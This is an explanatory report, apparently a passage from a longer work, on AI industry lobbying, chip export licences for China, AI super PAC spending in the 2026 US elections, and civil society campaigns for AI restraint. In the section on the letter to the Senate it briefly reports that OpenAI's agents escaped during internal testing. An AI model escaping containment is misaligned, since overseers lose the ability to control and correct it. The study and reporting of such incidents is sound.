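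OpenAI's positions in Washington and Brussels were convenient for the company. The proposal it supported in Washington had no bill attached and would probably have spared most of what it was then selling. In Brussels, where a draft law would have applied to its products, OpenAI asked for less regulation. A company's comments on a specific clause that would cost it money are better evidence of its intentions than its support for regulation in general.

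Those comments are often impossible to get. European law required the Commission to release OpenAI's paper, but the American Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Congress, so the public might never have seen a similar paper sent to a senator.

### Nvidia and chips for China

Nvidia lobbied for permission to sell powerful AI chips to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that American export controls would drive Chinese customers to Chinese chipmakers. The company spent $4.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, seven times its total for 2024. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, ran a $10 million lobbying campaign for the exports, according to a report covered in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's 'pitbull' lawyer ran $10 million lobbying campaign* (2026).

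In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The H200 was much better than any chip the company had been allowed to sell there, though it was not Nvidia's best.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then had to approve the licences. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, pressed his staff to work faster on H200 sales, three people told The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). He sometimes did so over the objections of other agencies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

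Between December 2025 and May 2026 the bureau approved licences to send China 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had requested. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the records in November, and Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the main figures. The technology company Tencent could buy 150,000 chips and Alibaba 75,000. Both appear on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the department added some of the approved buyers only after they had their licences. The records don't show how many chips reached China, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped".

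The committee published the records on 19 November 2026, the same day a new rule on advanced chips took effect. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia's chips in other countries without importing them. Within a year, Washington had allowed some direct sales to China and restricted this way around the limits on those sales.

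Policy moved in Nvidia's favour after its lobbying spending rose. Lobbying may have contributed, but the government also stood to collect a quarter of the revenue, and Trump was negotiating with Beijing over trade. Anthropic wants tighter controls, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls among its lobbying priorities for the second quarter of 2026, when it met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. Anthropic outspent Nvidia that quarter, but the bureau was still approving licences in May. If influence made the difference, Huang's access to the president probably mattered more than either company's lobbying budget.

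At an assumed price of $25,000 each, the approved chips would bring in about $22 billion. If half of that were profit, a $10 million lobbying campaign would pay for itself if it raised the chance of approval by a tenth of a percentage point. Lobbying can therefore be worth the expense for companies of this size even if it hardly works, so the fact that they lobby heavily is weak evidence that it works well.

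### What lobbying money changes

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the best-known study of how much money matters in lobbying, found that it explains little. Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists followed 98 issues on which lobbyists were working in Washington around the turn of the century. About 60% of the campaigns to change policy failed, and the resources of the two sides explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. Part of the reason is that rich and poor groups often end up on the same side, which partly cancels out the imbalance in resources between the sides. The other part is that the American system makes any change difficult, whoever wants it.

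This is less reassuring than it sounds for people who want binding rules on frontier AI. A company that is content without a federal law only has to preserve the status quo, which mostly happens without its effort because bills are hard to pass. An advocacy group that wants a licensing agency has to get a bill through both chambers and past the president. Nvidia did need a change, but the president could make it without a vote in Congress, where most of the obstacles are.

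The study also began with issues that already had lobbyists working on them, so it could not detect issues that companies had kept off the agenda. Experts in the 2024 interviews named agenda-setting more often than any other channel of influence. The study also covered a period before the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*, which freed corporations to spend without limit on elections. Lawmakers may listen more closely to a lobbyist whose client can also fund a super PAC.

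Spending totals are a poor measure of opposition to regulation because some of the money supports it. POGO noted that some companies favour more oversight, although Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, an advocacy group, told it that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic accounted for about 62% of what it and OpenAI together spent in the second quarter of 2026, and its priorities included AI safety standards, which would bind Anthropic too. It gives up less by lobbying for export controls, since those mainly hurt chipmakers and its Chinese competitors.

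## AI money in the 2026 United States elections

An industry super PAC can influence legislators even in races where it spends nothing. It collects far more money than any one campaign needs and makes sure politicians know it. It then spends heavily to defeat a few candidates who want to regulate the industry, and gives smaller sums to likely winners in both parties. Legislators who have watched a colleague lose may decide not to regulate the industry, in which case the super PAC seldom has to spend against them.

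The cryptocurrency industry built the model for this spending in 2024 with a super PAC called Fairshake, which spent about $200 million on candidates from both parties, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). When its best-known target, the Ohio Democratic senator Sherrod Brown, lost his seat, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate", as the technology writer Molly White recalls in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points that year, so Brown might well have lost anyway. The boast was still useful, because the method depends on other politicians believing that such spending can defeat them.

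The next year Congress passed a law on stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency such as the dollar. CNBC calls the law a result of the spending, though Trump wanted it too.

### Leading the Future, Public First and Meta

In August 2025 a group of AI investors and executives announced the political group Leading the Future, with more than $100 million already committed. In its launch statement, published by Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the group promised to elect "pro-innovation candidates" and oppose policies that would unduly constrain or delay American AI. Its first backers included Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data analysis company Palantir. One of its two strategists had worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, and the other for the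 Republican Mitt Romney.

The main super PAC passes money to two others, Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. Brockman, his wife, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025, according to the Washington news outlet NOTUS. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the whole network had raised more than $140 million by April 2026.

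Leading the Future also has a dark money arm, Build American AI. Such a group can run "issue ads" about a named candidate. NOTUS reports that the group only has to tell the tax authorities once a year how much it raised if the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". In November 2025, Build American AI began a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy and planned 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in one week, according to Newsio (2025).

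Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, launched a rival network, Public First, a few months after Leading the Future began. It consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs, one Democratic, one Republican and one bipartisan. The nonprofit had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It does not disclose its donors, although Anthropic has announced its own gifts.

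Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, explaining that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to groups opposing safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). In July it gave another $20 million and stated that Public First Action could use both donations only for public education and policy work, not to influence any candidate's election (Anthropic, 2026).

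The condition on Anthropic's gift matters less than it seems to. Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. By then it had about $60 million from other donors, so it could send this money without using Anthropic's gift. But the gift paid for educational work that the other donations might otherwise have had to cover, which left more of those donations available for elections. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money directly to a Public First super PAC.

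The two networks disagree about regulation less than their advertisements suggest. Leading the Future wants one national framework, while Public First opposes preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Both want to protect children online, and both helped the same candidate for governor of Florida, the Republican front-runner Byron Donalds. According to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026), Leading the Future pledged $5 million, and Public First ran advertisements citing his apparent opposition to preemption.

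Meta has concentrated on state politics. It started a super PAC called Meta California in August 2025 and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, a month later, according to the newsletter Democracy.News. Its committees were prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates in 2026, and it and Google created California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for that state's legislative races. Jenkins reported that by August more than $20 million in AI money had reached state contests, most of it from Meta and Google. This spending attracted less attention than the congressional races, but state campaigns usually cost much less, so each dollar may have more effect.

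### The primary in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly and former Palantir employee, wrote the bill that became the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. In 2026 he ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th district, which is so safely Democratic that the June primary would in effect choose the winner. Leading the Future set out to defeat him. It supported the final RAISE Act, which was weaker than his original bill, but CNBC found that the group opposed him largely because he had pushed for the stronger version.

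Defeating Bores could warn legislators elsewhere, though it could not change the law New York had already passed. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said that a politician who led a push for AI regulation without consulting the industry could expect an attack from Leading the Future, and one who led such a push could count on Public First's support.

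The two networks spent $21.3 million for and against Bores, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, took both figures from Federal Election Commission (FEC) records for The Intercept, a news outlet that is suing OpenAI over copyright. Spending by other AI groups brings the total to about $27 million, with $19 million supporting Bores and $8 million opposing him, so his allies outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one.

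Most of the advertisements were not about AI. Leading the Future attacked Bores, a Democrat, over Palantir's contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that carries out deportations, according to a blog by the agency Winsome Marketing. Palantir's co-founder Lonsdale was one of the network's backers. Public First replied that "right-wing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat. In Texas, American Mission, part of the same network, promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior", The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The network was attacking Bores for links to immigration enforcement that Trump himself had stepped up.

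A critic quoted by Common Dreams calls such advertisements "pretextual". They suit an issue that many people have opinions about but few vote on. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But when Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue.

Bores came a close second to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had backed him with $10 million. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

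Both sides had reason to be disappointed. Leading the Future had defeated Bores, its target, but had not kept a supporter of AI regulation out of Congress. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto, asked about the loss, said only that the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework. Kovacevich thought Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of regulation. Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

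Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios for *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. The attack made Bores famous, but he also had $19 million of advertising on his side, and nobody can say how much each contributed to his rise.

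A legislator in another state who proposes an AI bill might face an $8 million attack, but might also get national attention and twice as much money in support. Leading the Future's threat was weaker than Fairshake's from the start, because part of the AI industry was paying to protect its targets, while no part of the crypto industry had done the same for crypto's critics in 2024.

### The retreat before November

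After the primaries the two networks spent far less. By 26 October they had put only $8.5 million into the general election, $7.4 million of it from Leading the Future. Sledge found that just 5% of their direct spending over the whole cycle had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future still had money to spend, with $34 million in cash last reported. The only contested race it had entered was the South Carolina Senate race, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of the same analysis.

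Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the companies had misjudged the public. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen said they "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". An AI company's support could embarrass a candidate in a close race, as it did Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had help from an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that favours tougher regulation, commissioned the poll, and people tend to overstate how much a single fact would change their vote. The result is still consistent with the Gallup poll on local data centres.

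The election calendar may explain part of the drop. In a safe seat, the primary effectively decides the winner, so a group that wants allies in Congress will spend most of its money before the summer. Fox News described Leading the Future doing this in Georgia, Iowa and Montana, where it pledged $1.5 million to three Republicans in reliably Republican districts. The calendar can't explain why Leading the Future stayed out of almost all the close races in November, or why Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

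The FEC totals may also miss some political spending. In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million plan to help a dozen Republican members of Congress, but its network had reported only $1.1 million of general election spending by late October. The group may have dropped part of the plan, or paid for issue advertisements that don't count as election spending.

Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies that supplied services from advertising to consulting, so its filings do not show who ultimately did the work. The Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC in May that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future has said its methods are legal, and the FEC has too few members in office to rule on the complaint.

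### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's tracker, cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Press reports often say that crypto and AI companies spent $250 million on the midterms and lost. That figure also comes from White, and about $170 million of it was crypto money.

Most of the money spent on losing races also came from the crypto industry. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that, of the first twelve competitive races with a result, the crypto and AI industries' side lost nine, after spending $74.7 million on them. More than $64 million of that was crypto money spent in Ohio to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. White counts no AI money in three of the nine losses, in Ohio, Texas and Wisconsin. The table gives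 her figures for the competitive races that did involve AI money.

| Race | AI money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from Leading the Future | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican), from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary, from Public First | Lost |
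| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican), from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her, from Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican), from Public First | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary, from Public First | Won |
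| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (Republican), from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (Republican), mainly from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group outside the two main networks. About $7.6 million of the AI money in these races backed losers, and about $1.5 million backed the winning side. Stan gives a figure of $4.8 million for South Carolina, which would make the record slightly worse. Public First called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though it had also helped a losing Republican in Alabama.

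Neither network deserves much credit or blame for these results. Democrats ran in eight of the nine races and won all eight, so picking the Democrat each time would have predicted those outcomes without any knowledge of AI money. In the ninth race, in Nebraska, the Republican held off an independent.

The national swing toward Democrats was large enough to outweigh the advertising. *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (Yglesias, 2026) reports that Democrats took control of Congress and that the political climate was a little more than four points better for them than public information had suggested. In the Kansas Senate race, the Democrat ran 21 points ahead of the party's 2024 result, according to *RE* (2026), a memo from The Bench, a group that supported him. Any effect of the $81,000 that AI groups spent there would have been trivial beside a shift of that size.

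AI may have mattered more as an issue than as a source of money. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Those results don't show how much the issue affected candidate races, however, because a vote for senator also reflects opinions about the president, prices and much else.

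### Why the win rates mislead

Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed in the primaries, 25 had won by early July, one had lost and two had yet to face voters, CNBC calculated. Public First had won every race except Bores's. But AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, as Kovacevich pointed out, and incumbents usually win.

In 2026 Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White sorted the races by difficulty and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A group that backed the same 74 favourites and picked at random in the other 18 would expect to win 83 of 92, or 90%. Fairshake's record was far worse when measured by money, because about half of its $154.5 million went to the losing side.

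The AI networks probably changed the outcome of a few primaries. The most plausible case is North Carolina's 4th district, where Public First spent $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, a member of the House Democrats' commission on AI. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported her ahead by just over 1,000 votes, with a recount to come. Money spent in the last week could easily have decided a race that close. The Nation (2026) pointed out that her opponent, Nida Allam, had promised to take on the AI lobby, so Public First, which campaigns for AI safeguards, had helped to defeat a critic of the industry.

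AI and crypto groups spent millions of dollars on the Democratic primaries in Illinois and "lost often", Fortune (2026) reported. Jesse Jackson Jr., who was trying to return to Congress from Illinois, was the only candidate Leading the Future had backed who had lost by July.

### Donations and access

A super PAC that can't change many elections may still gain influence over the people who win them. The best evidence is a field experiment by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with its members who lived in their districts. Everyone due to attend was a campaign donor, but the organisation chose at random which offices to tell. When an office knew it would be meeting donors, senior policymakers made themselves available three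 to four times as often.

The difference can't be due to donors having better arguments or friendlier representatives, because the organisation assigned the offices at random. But the experiment measured access, and a legislator can meet a donor and then vote against the donor's wishes. It also concerned individual donors, while a super PAC spends money that the candidate never handles. Still, a member of Congress will know who paid for $500,000 of friendly advertising, and it would be odd if this led to less access than an ordinary donation.

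Spending on safe seats makes little sense as a way to win elections, so the best explanation for it is probably that donors wanted access to the winners. In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Matt Sledge suggested that donors might be trying to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members who can stop regulation may be as useful as members who can pass it. Blocking a bill is easier than passing one, so such friends are probably more useful to an opponent of strict regulation than to Public First.

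The Campaign Legal Center argues that the AI industry had already seen political spending work with the executive branch. AI companies and their leaders gave millions of dollars around Trump's second inauguration, and the group thinks they gained influence over policy in return. Trump had his own reasons to favour the industry, including the rivalry with China, so favourable policy after the donations doesn't prove that the donations caused it.

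The groups' threat to attack lawmakers has weakened more than the appeal of their gifts. Fairshake's reputation rested on Brown's defeat in 2024, but he won in 2026. White thinks lawmakers now have much less reason to fear such groups. Leading the Future never had a success like Brown's defeat to advertise. It ended the campaign with just over $20 million, enough for two more attacks on the scale of the one against Bores.

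## Civil society coalitions and campaigns

Most campaign groups have no super PAC, and American charities cannot legally support candidates, so they need other ways to influence the legislators, judges and regulators who can restrain a company.

### How groups without formal power can restrain a race

Campaigners usually begin by supplying information. A legislator who hears about a model only from its developer has to rely on the developer's account of its dangers, and a researcher with no financial stake in the model can give a second opinion. But politicians can accept that opinion and still do nothing, because they lose no votes by ignoring it. Campaigners therefore try to make voters care, through petitions, public meetings and the press, and then push each politician to take a public position. If a politician refuses, an opponent can raise the refusal at the next election.

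People can sue AI companies without majority support. Families sued Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, over the deaths of teenagers, and the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents. By November 2026, AI companies also faced lawsuits over loss of control, according to *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

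After a law passes, someone still has to check whether companies obey it. SB 53 requires companies to publish their safety frameworks, so anyone can compare the frameworks with what the companies do. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a small watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the act by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation.

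### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze is the closest precedent for a citizens' movement against an arms race. In 1979 several peace groups wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, told them that most Americans would support a halt that also bound the Soviet Union. She then helped to write a plan for the campaign, which the historian Lawrence Wittner describes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. The campaign would win over the peace groups first, then churches, unions and professional bodies, then the wider public, and only then enter electoral politics.

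By 1982 the nuclear freeze campaign had largely succeeded in building public support. Nearly a million people rallied in New York that June, and voters in nine of the ten states that held a referendum approved the freeze. Support averaged 72% in polls in 1983. Twenty-five national unions and almost every major religious body endorsed the freeze. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate defeated one, and President Reagan won re-election in 1984 without negotiating a freeze.

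Wittner nonetheless credits the movement with much of what came later. In April 1982, soon after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in Moscow in 1985, often met Western campaigners and took some of their advice. The two governments then agreed to the deepest nuclear cuts in their history.

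Others explain those cuts differently. George Bush said in 1992 that "peace through strength" had worked and that his side hadn't listened to "the nuclear freeze crowd". Wittner disputes this in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, using interviews with Reagan's officials. The historian Jon Peterson argues in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (2011) that Wittner gives the movement too much credit, because it had lost its force before Reagan's re-election campaign and failed to influence policy in the second term, when the treaties came. Peterson also notes that Reagan had belonged to a group favouring the abolition of atomic weapons in 1945, so he had his own reasons for the cuts.

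The freeze campaign influenced Congress, but only briefly. In December 1982 Congress held up money for the MX missile. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) called this the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history. The House released the money the following May, the same month it passed the freeze resolution. Arguably, the campaigners changed what the president said and gave him a political reason to negotiate, but he needed a willing partner in Moscow to reach any agreement.

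Forsberg's main idea, that both sides should stop, applies directly to AI. It answered the objection that restraint would let the rival win. But her campaign had an easier target in one respect, because a government can stop building its own missiles, whereas stopping private companies from training models takes a law or an agreement.

### What the groups want

The organisations that want to restrain AI companies started from very different worries, and only some of them set out to slow the race.

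| Groups | Examples | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk groups | Center for AI Safety, Future of Life Institute, Encode AI | Binding safety standards and independent testing of frontier models |
| Civil rights and consumer groups | Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Public Citizen, Consumer Reports | Protection from discrimination, surveillance and fraud |
| Unions | AFL-CIO, Writers Guild of America | A say in how employers use AI, and limits on replacing workers |
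| Faith groups | The Catholic Church, American evangelical leaders | Protection of human dignity, work and family life; limits on autonomous weapons |
| Child-safety groups | Common Sense Media, Heat Initiative | Restrictions on chatbots for minors |
| Data-centre opponents | More than 800 local groups in 49 American states | A halt to a particular building, or conditions on its water and power |
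| Pause and ban groups | PauseAI, ControlAI | An international halt to more capable models, or a ban on superintelligence |

Unions have a power the other groups lack, because their members can stop work. The Writers Guild struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract under which studios can't make writers use AI. Like most demands in the middle of the table, that protection doesn't limit which models OpenAI may train.

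Local opponents of data centres have obstructed the industry more than anyone who opposes it on safety grounds. They stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Frontier training needs huge data centres, so these campaigns could slow the race even if their organisers don't intend it. But a developer that loses one site can look for another, possibly abroad. Local opposition also delays companies because of where they build, regardless of how careful they are about safety.

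PauseAI, founded in 2023, is the largest international protest group concerned with human extinction from AI. Its biggest demonstration, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. Around the same time, a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead.

### Four public statements

Campaigners have drawn only small crowds, and have tried to compensate by getting prominent people to sign open letters. The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No leading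 company paused, and Elon Musk, the best-known signer, had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, that same month.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, signed by Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The executives could sign easily because it called for no particular action. It has still been useful to people who want action. British campaigners later opened an appeal to politicians by citing it, so that a legislator who doubts the risk has to disagree with the companies' own chief executives.

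In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand, that governments prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, as did Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. In September 2026 American lawmakers introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), and a British member of Parliament introduced another. The campaigners' demand had gone from an open letter to draft law in under a year, although OpenAI's July incident probably helped them more than the signatures did.

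On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the psychologist Steven Pinker, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics among the signers. The leaders of PauseAI also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

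These signers could agree on the statement partly because it proposes no policy. "Self-serving regulation" can mean rules that are too weak or rules that burden Anthropic's competitors, and some signers would object to the first while others would object to the second. Some also have a commercial interest. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI. The charge about the pledges is still accurate, because Anthropic did drop its promise to pause.

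Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November. It evidently did not deter investors, since Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion in the largest public offering ever. The statement may matter more to Anthropic's recruits, who care about its reputation for safety and are harder to replace than shareholders.

### The letter to the Senate

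The most specific list of demands from a broad American coalition came on 16 September 2026, when 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that signed the letter, published the text (ARI, 2026). The signers cited the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts", and asked that any federal framework for AI meet three conditions.

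The government would have to set mandatory, enforceable safety standards. This is a direct criticism of laws like SB 53, which a company can satisfy by writing its own weak framework. If an agency wrote the standards, a company that fell short of them would be breaking the law, regardless of what it had promised.

Independent auditors would have to examine both the models and how companies develop them. The signers called the companies' recent transparency commitments a step forward, but said they go only as far as the companies allow. By inspecting development, auditors might find a dangerous model before its release, which matters because OpenAI's agents had escaped during internal testing. The letter doesn't say who would choose or pay the auditors, and companies that did both could favour lenient ones.

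Federal law would also have to set minimum standards that states could exceed. If Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, for example, a state could still require a report within five. A federal law that barred stricter state rules could instead replace California's 15-day limit with one of 30 days. The signers feared that Congress would trade strong state laws for weak federal ones. The usual reply is that 50 sets of rules would be expensive to follow, but that argument is stronger for start-ups than for the handful of companies that train frontier models.

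Anthropic, a leading developer, had already asked for compulsory outside testing, which was close to what the letter demanded. The signers did not ask for licensing, a pause or a ban, which allowed Consumer Reports, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the campaign-finance group Issue One to sign alongside the Future of Life Institute. Eight of the 20 organisations work mainly on AI. No union, church, major civil rights organisation or group formed to fight data centres signed. At a similar stage, the freeze campaign had the support of unions and most of the country's churches, and was established in three-quarters of congressional districts.

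Thirteen days after the letter, the White House announced its voluntary accord with the companies, which met none of the three conditions.

### ControlAI in Westminster

Since late 2024, staff at ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligence, have been contacting British politicians individually to brief them on the risk of extinction and ask them to sign a statement. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI.

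*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* is the fullest assessment of the campaign's results. lgonza wrote it with another member of Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. By 5 May 2026, after 16 months, 125 politicians had signed. About three staff did most of the work, in more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign when they met ControlAI, 48.5% later signed. Supporters also sent more than 10,000 emails, which produced perhaps five to ten of the signatures.

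A conversion rate of nearly half is high, though politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who don't. lgonza compared the campaign with eight others and judged it among the fastest in recent British history, but the ranking depends on which legislators are counted. Of the 125 signers, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and about half of the remaining 93 sat in the unelected House of Lords. This leaves roughly 46 members of the House of Commons, or 35 a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign in the comparison, recruited 192 in five and a half years, which is also 35 a year, and a campaign for a referendum on the European Union recruited 87 in about one year. ControlAI's pace is still notable because its issue was new and it had no political contacts.

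ControlAI was also competing with a much larger lobbying effort by the industry. From the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, British ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, but ControlAI was mostly briefing backbenchers, who can't make policy.

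The signatures led to parliamentary action, including two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped him, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI had drafted. Three days later more than 70 members of both houses asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. They included 15 former ministers, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

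*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government declined to back the ban but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law without the government's help. Such bills mainly serve to get a subject discussed and make ministers state a position.

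Sobel's supporters had also asked Burnham to seek an international agreement when Britain took over the presidency of the G20. On 30 November he promised to put AI at the top of the agenda. Burnham attributed his concern to recent conversations with the government's AI Security Institute and the heads of AI laboratories, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). ControlAI's campaign may still have made his promise easier by showing that politicians in several parties would welcome it.

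Not all of the campaign's supporters want less racing. Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that success would include heavy investment in Britain's own AI capabilities (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026). A country can fund ordinary AI while banning superintelligence, but a government that has paid for a national AI industry may find it harder to restrain it.

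### Insiders who speak out

Campaigners depend on employees for much of what they know about unreleased models. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). No campaign group had reached an audience that large with the same message.

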